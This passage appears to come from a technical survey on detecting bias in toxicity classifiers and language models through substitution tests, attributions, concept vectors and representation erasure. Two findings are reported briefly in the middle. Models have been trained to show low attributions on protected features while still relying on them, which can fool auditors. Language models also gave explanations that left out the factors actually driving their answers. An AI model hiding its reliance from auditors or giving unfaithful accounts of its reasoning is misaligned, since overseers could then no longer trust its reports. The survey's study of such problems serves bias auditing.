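These results cover only two target groups, and the false alarm rates rest on only 45 harmless sentences per group, so a rate of 2% represents a single sentence. HateCheck sentences also average about nine words. A longer comment would have many more gaps, and Balkır and colleagues found that the filler's text got worse as the number of gaps grew.

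The fillers also change more than the target of the hatred. "I hate [identity term]" became "I hate surprises" in one sample and "This is a subreddit I hate" in another. This variety covers cases a handwritten test would miss, but the change in prediction may come from the new grammar or topic.

Balkır and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT's mask token in the gaps instead of words. Sufficiency changed by at most 0.01 in all twelve combinations, which is surprising given how different the texts are. Necessity fell in every case, including from 0.54 to 0.19 for "women" in the Founta abuse classifier. Necessity therefore depends on the filler as well as the classifier, so figures from studies with different fillers can't be compared directly.

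The distinction also matters outside hate speech. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, found a similar effect in eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. When the models rated the risk of a prompt, replacing a risky passage with a differently worded one of the same kind changed the rating less often than replacing it with one chosen for contrast. They also used each of the two scores to rank the factors that each model had named as most important. The two rankings correlated at 0.38 to 0.87 in this task, but only 0.18 to 0.35 when the models chose financial advisers for clients.

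Better language models can write better fillers. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps while keeping every unmasked word, using 20 samples per text. On 50 hateful or offensive posts, they measured how well attributions picked out the words human annotators highlighted, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.627, compared with 0.336 for ordinary LIME and 0.521 for SHAP. This evidence is limited because annotators highlight what makes a post hateful, which isn't necessarily what made the classifier flag it. A rival method that paraphrased whole texts failed on 86% of the posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked toxic text.

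Generating the altered texts is also slow. Balkır and colleagues needed 66,120 of them for 120 short sentences, which took about six hours on an ordinary processor, or three minutes per sentence. Using mask tokens instead is faster, but it works only with models like BERT.

### From single words to a whole dataset

Partly to avoid that drawback, the same research group turned from studying words in a single text to studying concepts across a dataset. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) examined the concept of describing a protected group with negative emotion words. This concept occurs both in hateful sentences ("[Identity term] are disgusting") and in objections to them ("You have to stop calling [identity term] disgusting"). A classifier that treats the concept as sufficient for a hateful label flags the objections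 as well as the hateful sentences.

The measure is 1 minus the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of such sentences, averaged over all thresholds. A classifier that gave both kinds of sentence the same scores would get 0.5. One trained on offensive tweets got 0.50, and two others got 0.40 and 0.41.

Nejadgholi and colleagues then looked for a measure that needs no labelled test sentences. They found the direction in the network's internal representation that separates examples of the concept from random text, and took the derivative of the log-odds along it. The average size of the positive derivatives was 0.15 for the tweet classifier and 0.04 and 0.05 for the other two, so the tweet classifier was again the worst by this measure. They recommend using these numbers only to compare classifiers.

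### What newer classifiers get wrong

Older tools still show high sufficiency. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on text written by language models and found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. One sample that detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome".

Language models prompted to act as classifiers label abuse as hate speech when it doesn't target a protected group, an error associated with low necessity, more often than they label harmless mentions of protected groups as hate speech. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 misclassified 8% of HateCheck's neutral mentions of protected groups and 15% of the positive ones, but 59% of the abuse of unprotected groups and 62% of the abuse of individuals.

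Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) above 0.95. They all got the same 26 cases wrong, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical apart from the identity term, most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared.

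Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash still missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. Röttger and colleagues saw a larger gap of this kind in 2020, when one of their BERT classifiers misclassified sentences about women roughly twice as often as those about other groups. Balkır and colleagues' scores can't reveal such misses, because they cover only hateful sentences that the classifier flags. Swapping the identity term does reveal them, as when Hy4 Preview flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the same sentence about women.

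## How well attributions find the predictions that substitution changes

A reliance score and a substitution test measure different things. But if large attributions on identity terms usually accompany large score changes, a developer could use the attributions to find biased predictions without writing counterfactual texts. Wang and colleagues tested this on hate speech detection.

The researchers used comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, that mention Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. Each comment mentions only one group within its category. They left out comments that insult the group itself, because a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity. They trained two older networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on these comments, and prompted three small language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to classify each comment as toxic or non-toxic.

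For every prediction they computed attributions with up to 16 variants of common methods. Instead of adding up the attributions on identity terms, their reliance score keeps only the one with the largest absolute value:

$$R_{\max}(x) = \phi_{j^*}(x), \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in I(x)} |\phi_j(x)|$$

Sums and averages gave similar results. They correlated this score with individual unfairness, the absolute difference between a text's score and the average score of its counterfactual texts. They did this separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values of the correlations to get what they call the *fairness correlation*.

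### Within a single model

The table shows fairness correlations for race on Civil Comments. As before, "length" and "average" are two ways of reducing the many values for one word to a single number.

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign removed | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
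| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and gradient lengths did best on Qwen3-4B. Both did reasonably well across models, datasets and protected attributes, and in a smaller test on the sentiment of tweets. But even the best correlations leave much of the variation in individual unfairness unexplained. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of it, and 0.32 for about 10%.

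Occlusion's success is not surprising, since its attribution is one of the two numbers whose difference gives the effect of a swap. Gradient length is connected to substitution by an approximation. If a swap moves a word's embedding from $e$ to $e'$, then for a small move

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \approx |\nabla_e f \cdot (e'-e)| \le \|\nabla_e f\|\,\|e'-e\|$$

so a short gradient means that no nearby replacement can change the score much. A long gradient only means that some replacement could.

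Wang and colleagues think the averaged versions do worse because they have to get the direction of each word's contribution right, whereas lengths and attention weights have no direction. Direction doesn't help here, because individual unfairness is an absolute difference. Suppose the identity terms in four comments have attributions of 0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0, and swapping them changes the scores by 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. The correlation between attributions and changes is zero, but it becomes perfect if the signs are dropped. Averaging the plain gradient creates another problem, because the average is the slope in the direction in which every embedding value rises equally, and that direction doesn't lead to any particular word.

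### Bias or uncertainty

Wang and colleagues also split Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions on the race comments in half by gradient length. Individual unfairness averaged 5.02 percentage points in the half with longer gradients and 0.09 in the other, so the half with longer gradients accounted for about 98% of the total.

Some of this probably reflects the model's confidence, since derivatives and score changes both tend to be larger when a score is far from 0 and 1. The reason doesn't matter to someone who only wants a list of predictions to check, but ranking predictions by how close their scores are to 0.5 might have produced a similar list without any attributions. Wang and colleagues don't report comparing the attributions with that ranking or with attributions on neutral words.

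*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) shows why such controls matter. It examines methods that give a bias score to each attention head, one of the units in a language model that compute attention weights. A score based only on response length, with no information about fairness, correlated with the bias scores at −0.950 in a Qwen model and −0.768 in a Llama model. In the Qwen model, nine of the ten heads that ranked highest for bias were also among the ten most associated with shorter responses.

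### Choosing between models

Attributions were much less useful for picking the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each trained network, one ordinary and six trained to be less biased, and four ways of prompting each language model. They ranked these options by average absolute reliance score on validation texts and checked the ranking against individual unfairness on test texts. The alternative was to rank them by running the substitutions on the validation texts too.

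No attribution method consistently matched the substitutions. Even the better methods did well only in some cases. Occlusion, for example, ranked the Qwen3-4B prompts well for gender and religion. Substitution ranked them perfectly, but this is less impressive because there were only four prompts, and validation and testing used the same measure. The comparison still reflects a developer's choice, because anyone who can compute reliance scores can usually run substitutions too.

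When Wang and colleagues tried to predict group disparities instead of individual unfairness, neither reliance scores nor the same disparities measured on the validation texts did better than chance.

They suggest that attributions work within a model but not between models because training a model to be less biased also changes how it distributes attributions. A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Take two versions of the toy classifier:

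| | Weight of "gay" | Weight of "straight" | Average occlusion attribution | Score change after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3 | 3 | 0.612 | 0 |
| Version B | 1 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.150 |

The figures are for "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". Version A relies heavily on the words "gay" and "straight" but treats them alike, as a model might after training on texts with the identity terms swapped. Version B has a much lower average attribution, but its scores, unlike Version A's, depend on which group the sentence mentions.

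Differences in scale also make attributions hard to compare. *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion* (2024) calls it invalid to compare average SHAP values between models and compares feature ranks instead. Raw sizes can mislead even within one model. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of court cases, says that the attribution on a 768-number text embedding isn't comparable to the attribution on a single number, such as a defendant's count of prior cases. It therefore standardises the attributions, and separately swaps demographic values to measure how far the predictions move.

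### Penalising reliance during training

Wang and colleagues also penalised reliance on identity terms during training, much as earlier researchers had done with integrated gradients and occlusion. The penalty consistently reduced the difference in false negative rates between groups for race, gender and religion. It also reduced individual unfairness for race and the difference in accuracy for gender. Overall accuracy usually changed little. Gradient × input (by length) and attention weights gave the most dependable results.

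The penalty on integrated gradients, tested only for race in BERT, cut the difference in false negative rates from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points and individual unfairness from 3.6 to 3.0. Accuracy fell by a point or less. But a closely related version raised the difference in *false positive* rates from 1.0 to 3.7 points.

An earlier study found that lowering attributions in this way could make fairness worse. Wang and colleagues attribute their different result to how they chose the strength of the penalty. They picked the value that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation texts, whereas the earlier study considered only accuracy. They also chose the strength separately for each fairness measure, so their results show that the penalty can reduce several disparities, but not that it can reduce them all in the same model.

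Combining the penalty with other remedies seemed to reduce unfairness further. A penalty on gradient × input alone lowered individual unfairness for race to 1.47 points, and adding a training set with balanced groups lowered it to 0.012. Wang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and give no accuracies for them. Accuracy matters because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would have an individual unfairness of 0.

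### After a model has learned to lower its attributions

A low attribution is weaker evidence of low dependence once someone has trained the model to produce it. Researchers have trained models that show low attributions on protected features while still depending on them. Even a developer who wants to reduce bias may lower a model's attributions more than its dependence.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models trained with penalties for race. Occlusion and the lengths of the gradient, gradient × input and DeepLift vectors (DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input) stayed about as informative as before, and sometimes became more informative. Attention weights became much less informative, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. Integrated gradients also became less informative when the penalty was on gradients.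 A sensible precaution is to audit a model with a different method from the one used in training, preferably occlusion, because it measures an actual change in output.

The test covered only race in BERT, using models whose developers were trying to make predictions fairer. It doesn't show that any of the methods would expose a model trained to deceive an auditor.

### Faithful attributions are not always the useful ones

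The faithfulness of an attribution is how well it describes the model's behaviour. Developers might expect the most faithful attributions to be the best at finding bias. One common measure of faithfulness, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's score falls when the words with the highest attributions are masked.

On BERT, the faithfulness of an attribution method, measured by comprehensiveness, was almost unrelated to its fairness correlation. Across the 15 methods tried, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.04. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network's layers, had the highest comprehensiveness, 16.1, but a fairness correlation of only 0.40. Occlusion with the sign removed had the highest fairness correlation, 0.66, but a comprehensiveness of 0.8.

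Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear link, but the same rank correlation is about 0.56 in their figures for Qwen3-4B, partly because occlusion and the gradient lengths do fairly well on both measures. This is only weak evidence of a link, since there are just 15 methods and many are variants of each other.

They give two reasons why the measures can diverge. Faithfulness is measured over every word in the text, while the fairness correlation uses only the identity terms. Faithfulness tests also mask words, while individual unfairness is measured by swapping one group for another. A method can correctly rank "hate", "stupid" and "Muslim" by their effect on the score when masked without showing how the score would change if "Muslim" became "Christian".

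### Language models as judges of bias

Asking a language model whether its own predictions were biased is simpler than computing attributions, but in one test the model flagged predictions that substitution hardly changed. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes or biases related to race had influenced each of its 4,000 answers. It answered yes for 86, all of which had classified the comment as toxic. Individual unfairness averaged 0.065 percentage points for these 86 and 2.59 for the rest.

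GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better when judging the same predictions. The 399 it flagged averaged 4.42 points, against 2.35 for the others. The half of the predictions with the longest gradients still averaged more, at 5.02 points, even though it was five times as large as the flagged group.

In another version, the judge chose the five words that most influenced the answer, and Wang and colleagues counted the prediction as biased if an identity term was among them. Both models flagged about half the predictions this way. The flagged predictions averaged 3.55 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.33 for GPT-OSS-120B, roughly twice the average for the rest. The five-word list is in effect a crude attribution, and it was more informative than Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no answer.

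Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in *Walk the Talk?*, which studied the explanations that language models give for their own answers. They edited one concept in a question at a time, such as the wealth of the people described, and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. They compared this effect with how often the explanations mentioned the concept. For one question about which of two men was incompetent, wealth had by far the largest effect of any concept on GPT-4o's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned wealth. Across the 30 questions in this test, the two GPT models consistently left identity out of their explanations, whether or not it had affected the answer.

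Omissions of this kind also occur in the next generation of models. In one case from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned over $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction when the person's race changed from white to Black and their marital status from never married to divorced. Since both changed at once, the case doesn't show that race caused the reversal. It was chosen as an example of a highly misleading explanation, so it is little evidence of how common such explanations are.

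Irrelevant features of a text can also change a judge's verdict. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked four language models whether passages favoured one of two people, before and after introducing typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation. With about as much noise as real user text contains, Llama 3.1 8B changed 4.3% to 12.3% of its verdicts, compared with 1.7% to 2.1% for GPT-5.4 and 0.7% to 1.8% for Gemma 4 12B. Changes from "neutral" to "biased" were much more common than the reverse, by up to 120 to 1. The judges assessed bias in passages rather than in a classifier's predictions, but a developer using one on messy comments should expect some false alarms.

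### People reading attributions

Human reviewers can also use attributions. In a small study by Wang and colleagues, people looked at 48 predictions with the influential words highlighted and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when the highlights came from occlusion without signs, and at 0.40 when they came from attention weights. The correlation was only 0.12 with gradient × input by length, although participants found those highlights the easiest to interpret.

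People can notice possible bias without making better decisions. Schoeffer (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who could override a model's guesses about occupations from biographies, and concluded that highlighting words is not a reliable way to make outcomes fairer. Gallaga found, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, that participants overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlights fell on gendered words rather than words relevant to the job, but those overrides were no more accurate. A prediction can be correct even if a gendered word influenced it.

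### Whether fairer models have better explanations

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, asked whether improving a classifier's fairness also improves its explainability, and vice versa. They trained classifiers on biographies from five medical occupations and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Five of their methods were meant to improve fairness, and three others were meant to improve explanations by making the classifier select a few words or paragraphs and base its prediction on those alone.

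Neither the fairness methods nor the explanation methods reliably helped with the other goal. On the biographies, the most successful fairness method cut the gap in F1 score between men and women from 2.0 to 1.0 points, but the match between its attributions and the words that human annotators had marked was slightly lower (49.4% against 52.0%). On the court cases, one explanation method raised the match with the reference paragraphs from 48.8% to 57.1%, but the gap between Eastern European and other states widened from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

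This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because Brandl and colleagues measured fairness as equal accuracy and judged explanations by their faithfulness and their match with human choices. None of these measures captures reliance on identity terms. When they did look at gendered words, the attributions showed classifiers relying on them. In one artificial training set, every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. Most of the classifiers then failed to recognise a single male nurse in the test set, and their attributions showed "she" counting for nurse and "he" against it. Only the classifier trained and tested on gender-neutral text did reasonably well on male nurses.

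More recent work trains classifiers to highlight the words that people would. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2026) reports explanations 2.4 times better than those of earlier methods, with similar fairness. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports smaller differences between groups in how well the highlights matched people's choices, but cautions that a better match doesn't guarantee that the highlighted words caused the prediction.

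### When attributions are worth computing

If a classifier distinguishes two groups and a good counterfactual text exists, attributions add little to detecting bias. Running the classifier once more, on the counterfactual, gives the score change directly, often in less time. On Qwen3-4B, attention weights, which need little more than an ordinary run of the model, took 0.11 seconds per comment, gradients took 0.24 seconds, and occlusion of every word took 4.2 seconds.

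Computing gradients first can save work when there are many groups to test. Testing one comment against 49 other identity terms takes 49 extra runs, while computing a gradient takes about as much compute as two runs. A developer could compute gradients for every comment and run the substitutions only on the half with the largest gradients, which would cut the work almost in half. In the Qwen3-4B results for race, that half contained nearly all of the individual unfairness, but nobody has shown that this holds for fifty terms.

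Attributions also seem to work with an incomplete word list. When Wang and colleagues computed reliance from five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her"), the scores predicted the effect of swapping all 222 words per gender almost as well as scores computed from the full list. Pronouns are probably the most common gendered words in comments, so a short list may work less well for religion or race.

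The hardest cases are texts for which nobody can write a fair counterfactual. Brandl and colleagues couldn't neutralise the country in their court cases, because the names of places and organisations reveal it throughout. A developer could still compute attributions for those names, but the evidence that attributions find biased predictions comes from texts where substitution was possible, and it may not carry over to these cases. A low reliance score would be particularly hard to interpret. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that proxies can absorb the attribution that would otherwise fall on the protected attribute. In the court cases, for example, a classifier could put little weight on "Romania" and a lot on the names of Romanian courts.

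## Attributes carried by dialect, style or topic

A text can reveal its author's group without containing any identity terms. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* uses 33,600 Amazon book reviews, most of which never mention the reviewer's gender. A model trained to predict gender from these reviews, with labels guessed from the reviewers' names, still associates words like "narrative" and "characters" with women. Substitution tests and reliance scores can't measure anything in such texts because both need an identity term.

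A classifier's outputs can still be compared between groups, but the result is hard to interpret. A BERT classifier's rate of positive predictions differed by 19 percentage points between women's and men's book reviews. Women's reviews were in fact positive about 20 points more often, so a perfect classifier would show nearly the same difference. Penalising the classifier when a second network could guess the reviewer's gender from its predictions cut the difference to 7 points, but accuracy fell from 93.6% to 76.2%. Neither difference is enough to tell whether the classifier reacts to how women write or only to how much they liked the books. Testing that requires texts that express the same thing in different ways.

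### The same message in two dialects

African American English (AAE) is a dialect spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 6% to "I saw him yesterday" and 95% to its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday". AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

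Few tweets come with a translation, so for larger datasets Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. In two widely used training sets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated with the raters' labels, at 0.42 for "offensive" in one and 0.35 for "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on each set and compared its errors on the two dialects.

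| Training set and label | False positives, AAE | False positives, white-aligned English | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets, even though it wrongly flagged them five times as often. Presumably raters had labelled most of the AAE tweets in that set offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them was usually right. Comparing only accuracy would have suggested that the classifier favoured AAE.

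These false positive rates are also accurate only if the raters' labels are correct. To test the labels, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets and told some of the workers each tweet's likely dialect. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), workers averaged 0.55 without this information and 0.44 with it. Some of the original labels were therefore probably too harsh, in which case the table understates the classifiers' errors on AAE. But the researchers acknowledge that workers may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

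*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a later study in which classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets all flagged African American English (AAE) as abusive substantially more often. It also cites a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

### Judging a speaker by dialect

Sociolinguists have long played people recordings of the same message in two dialects and asked what the speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this "matched guise" technique to language models. They took 2,019 AAE tweets with translations into Standard American English (SAE), put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to words like "lazy" and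 "intelligent". The association of a word $w$ with AAE is the average log ratio over the $n$ pairs:

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(w \mid t_i^{\text{AAE}})}{p(w \mid t_i^{\text{SAE}})}$$

This is a substitution test with a whole sentence in place of a word, and a signed average like ScoreSens.

The study covered twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt mentioned African Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A test that only swapped "Black" and "white" could have missed GPT-4's negative associations with AAE.

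The models also made hypothetical decisions about the speakers. In trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, their outputs favoured conviction for 68.7% of AAE texts and 62.1% of SAE texts. For defendants guilty of murder, the outputs favoured a death sentence for 27.7% of AAE texts and 22.8% of SAE texts. Larger models processed AAE better but had stronger negative associations with it. Training with human feedback made GPT-3.5's explicit statements about African Americans much more favourable than GPT-3's, but had no significant effect on its associations with the dialect.

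A translation also standardizes spelling and grammar, so part of the difference could come from a bias against non-standard writing in general. Hofmann and colleagues tested this and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against every deviation from SAE was enough to explain the results. Single features of AAE, such as using "finna" to mark the immediate future, evoked the stereotypes on their own.

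Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs with three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They still rated AAE tweets worse, and the difference grew when they saw both versions side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants. One of the measures divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

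$$d = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d}$$

A larger $d$ can mean that the ratings moved further apart or only that they differed more consistently. Kondapally and colleagues also computed the counterfactual gap, which helps distinguish the two.

Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that explicit stereotypes were milder. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while this prompt named a way of speaking. Training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the SAE version reduced the disparity for some traits when it saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

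Comparing other dialects helps separate the effect of race from that of prestige. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared language models' housing-related judgements of speakers of SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found bias related to both racial identity and the prestige of the variety. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested three language models' toxicity judgements on 60 language varieties. The judgements varied with dialect, and the models' agreement with humans was weaker than their consistency across dialects.

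Parallel texts are expensive because someone who knows both dialects has to write or check them. For topic, they may not exist, because a review of one book can't be translated into a review of another. Some researchers therefore look for the attribute in the numbers that a network computes from a text.

### A direction for a concept

Before producing a score, a network such as BERT turns the whole text into a list of several hundred numbers, its representation $r(x)$. If texts that share a concept have similar representations, a researcher can find a direction that points towards them. This direction is a *concept activation vector*, $v_C$. The researcher then takes the derivative of the log-odds $z$ along it and reports the share of texts for which the derivative is positive:

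$$S_C(x) = \nabla z(r(x)) \cdot v_C, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

The method needs the classifier's weights, some examples of the concept and a set $X$ of ordinary texts. It returns a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't need a word list, so the concept can be a dialect, a tone or a kind of insult.

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, used concept activation vectors to find out why older classifiers missed anti-Asian abuse during the pandemic. They used 100 examples to define explicit abuse (with insults or profanity), another 100 to define implicit abuse (such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus"), and 2,000 random tweets as $X$.

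| Classifier's training data | F1, mostly explicit abuse | F1, mostly implicit abuse | TCAV, explicit | TCAV, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Tweets from before the pandemic | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Tweets about East Asia during the pandemic | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The two older classifiers handled explicit abuse fairly well and implicit abuse badly, and their TCAV scores match.

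The direction is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The usual procedure is to train a linear classifier to separate the concept's examples from random texts, and use the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that the results varied so much with the choice of random texts that they couldn't reproduce them. They instead averaged the representations of five examples at a time, and repeated this 1,000 times.

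When directions were computed by averaging, a set of random tweets with no common concept had a TCAV score of 0.00 for every classifier. But an irrelevant direction should raise the log-odds about as often as it lowers them. The score was presumably zero because an average of tweets points towards whatever all tweets share, and most tweets are harmless. Nejadgholi and colleagues returned to fitted boundaries in their 2023 study, and random tweets then scored 0.5 to 0.7. Interpreting a TCAV score therefore requires comparing it with the score of random examples computed the same way.

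The share of positive derivatives also does not measure their size. In the 2023 study, the concept of describing a protected group with negative emotion words had a TCAV score of 1 in two of the three classifiers, and only the average size of the derivatives distinguished the two. However, the average size was unreliable for comparing concepts within one classifier. In the classifier trained on the Civil Comments data, it was 0.05 for disgust and 0.02 for anger, but the classifier over-relied on anger much more than on disgust (0.35 against 0.13) when tested on sentences written for each emotion.

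Correlated concepts are harder to deal with. Imagine a representation with just two numbers: $s$ is 1 if a tweet contains a swear word, and $d$ is 1 if it is in AAE. The classifier ignores dialect:

$$z = -2 + 3s$$

Suppose 60% of the AAE tweets contain a swear word. Averaging their representations gives the direction $(0.6, 1)$, and the derivative along it is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ for every text. The TCAV score for AAE is therefore 1, although changing $d$ never changes the classifier's score. Subtracting the average representation of SAE translations that keep the swear words gives the direction $(0, 1)$ and a derivative of zero. Parallel texts are therefore useful here too, because they differ in dialect and little else.

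### Reading an attribute is not the same as using it

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from another network's representation. If the probe is accurate, the representation contains the attribute. In the two-number example, a probe can predict the dialect perfectly from $d$, but the toxicity classifier gives $d$ no weight.

The same is likely true of real networks. BERT learns general features of language before anyone trains it to detect toxicity, and information that helps predict missing words can stay in the representation even if the later task doesn't need it. In *LEACE* (2023), linear probes identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, best from BERT's earlier layers, but removing this information affected the network's word predictions mainly at layer 11, near the end. An auditor who chose the layer where a probe worked best would have missed most of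 this effect.

### Removing the attribute

Amnesic probing tests for use directly. It removes an attribute from the representation, runs the rest of the network and measures how much the output changes. The inputs are the network's weights and a set of texts labelled with the attribute. If $E$ is the removal, the effect on one text is

$$\Delta(x) = f(r(x)) - f(E(r(x)))$$

where $f$ now stands for the part of the network that turns a representation into a score. No edited text is necessary, so this works for a dialect that nobody can translate.

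The result depends heavily on the choice of $E$. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction that the classifier uses from the representation, and repeats. According to *LEACE*, the attribute could still be partly predicted from BERT's representations after 20 rounds, even though INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions. A change in output after removing that much may have little to do with the attribute.

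LEACE finds the smallest edit that leaves no covariance between the representation and the attribute $A$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(E(r(x)),\, A\big) = 0$$

No linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) applies this kind of edit to amnesic probing.

In the two-number example, suppose half of the tweets are in AAE, and 60% of those and 20% of the others contain a swear word. Erasing $d$ alone would leave $s$, which also predicts dialect. LEACE sets $d$ to 0.5 in every tweet, lowers $s$ by 0.2 in AAE tweets and raises it by 0.2 in the rest, so that $s$ averages 0.4 in both groups.

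| Tweet | $s$ before | $s$ after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, swear word | 1 | 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.599 |
| AAE, no swear word | 0 | −0.2 | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| Other, swear word | 1 | 1.2 | 0.731 | 0.832 |
| Other, no swear word | 0 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.198 |

Every score changes, although the classifier never used dialect. Erasing dialect also removed part of the swearing, much as changing every cue to religion changed "mosque" as well as "Muslim". The estimate of 0.132 for the first tweet is reasonable if an auditor counts swearing as a proxy for dialect, but the right answer is zero if the auditor thinks a toxicity classifier should count swear words. A later method, SPLINCE, addresses this conflict by also preserving the representation's covariance with the task, according to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026).

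The edit also leaves information about dialect in $s$, which is now 0.8 or −0.2 in AAE tweets and 1.2 or 0.2 in the others. A linear classifier can't separate the two groups using these values, but the later layers of a neural network could, because they can compute nonlinear functions. An unchanged output after linear erasure is therefore weak evidence that the output doesn't depend on dialect when many layers follow the edit.

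### Training a second model to forget

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) instead remove a concept by further training a language model such as BERT with two kinds of task added. One trains the model to discard information about the concept, and the other trains it to keep a related concept that might otherwise be lost too. If the concept is dialect, for example, the second task might preserve information about swearing. The researchers then train a new classifier on the altered representation and subtract the original classifier's output from the new one's.

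This method addresses correlated concepts directly and doesn't require the concept to lie along a straight line. But choosing which related concepts to keep requires a causal graph of how the concepts affect each other and the text. The method also compares two separately trained classifiers, so part of the difference may come from the retraining. And since it only removes concepts, it is better at estimating the effect of making a text's dialect unrecognisable than the effect of changing AAE to SAE.

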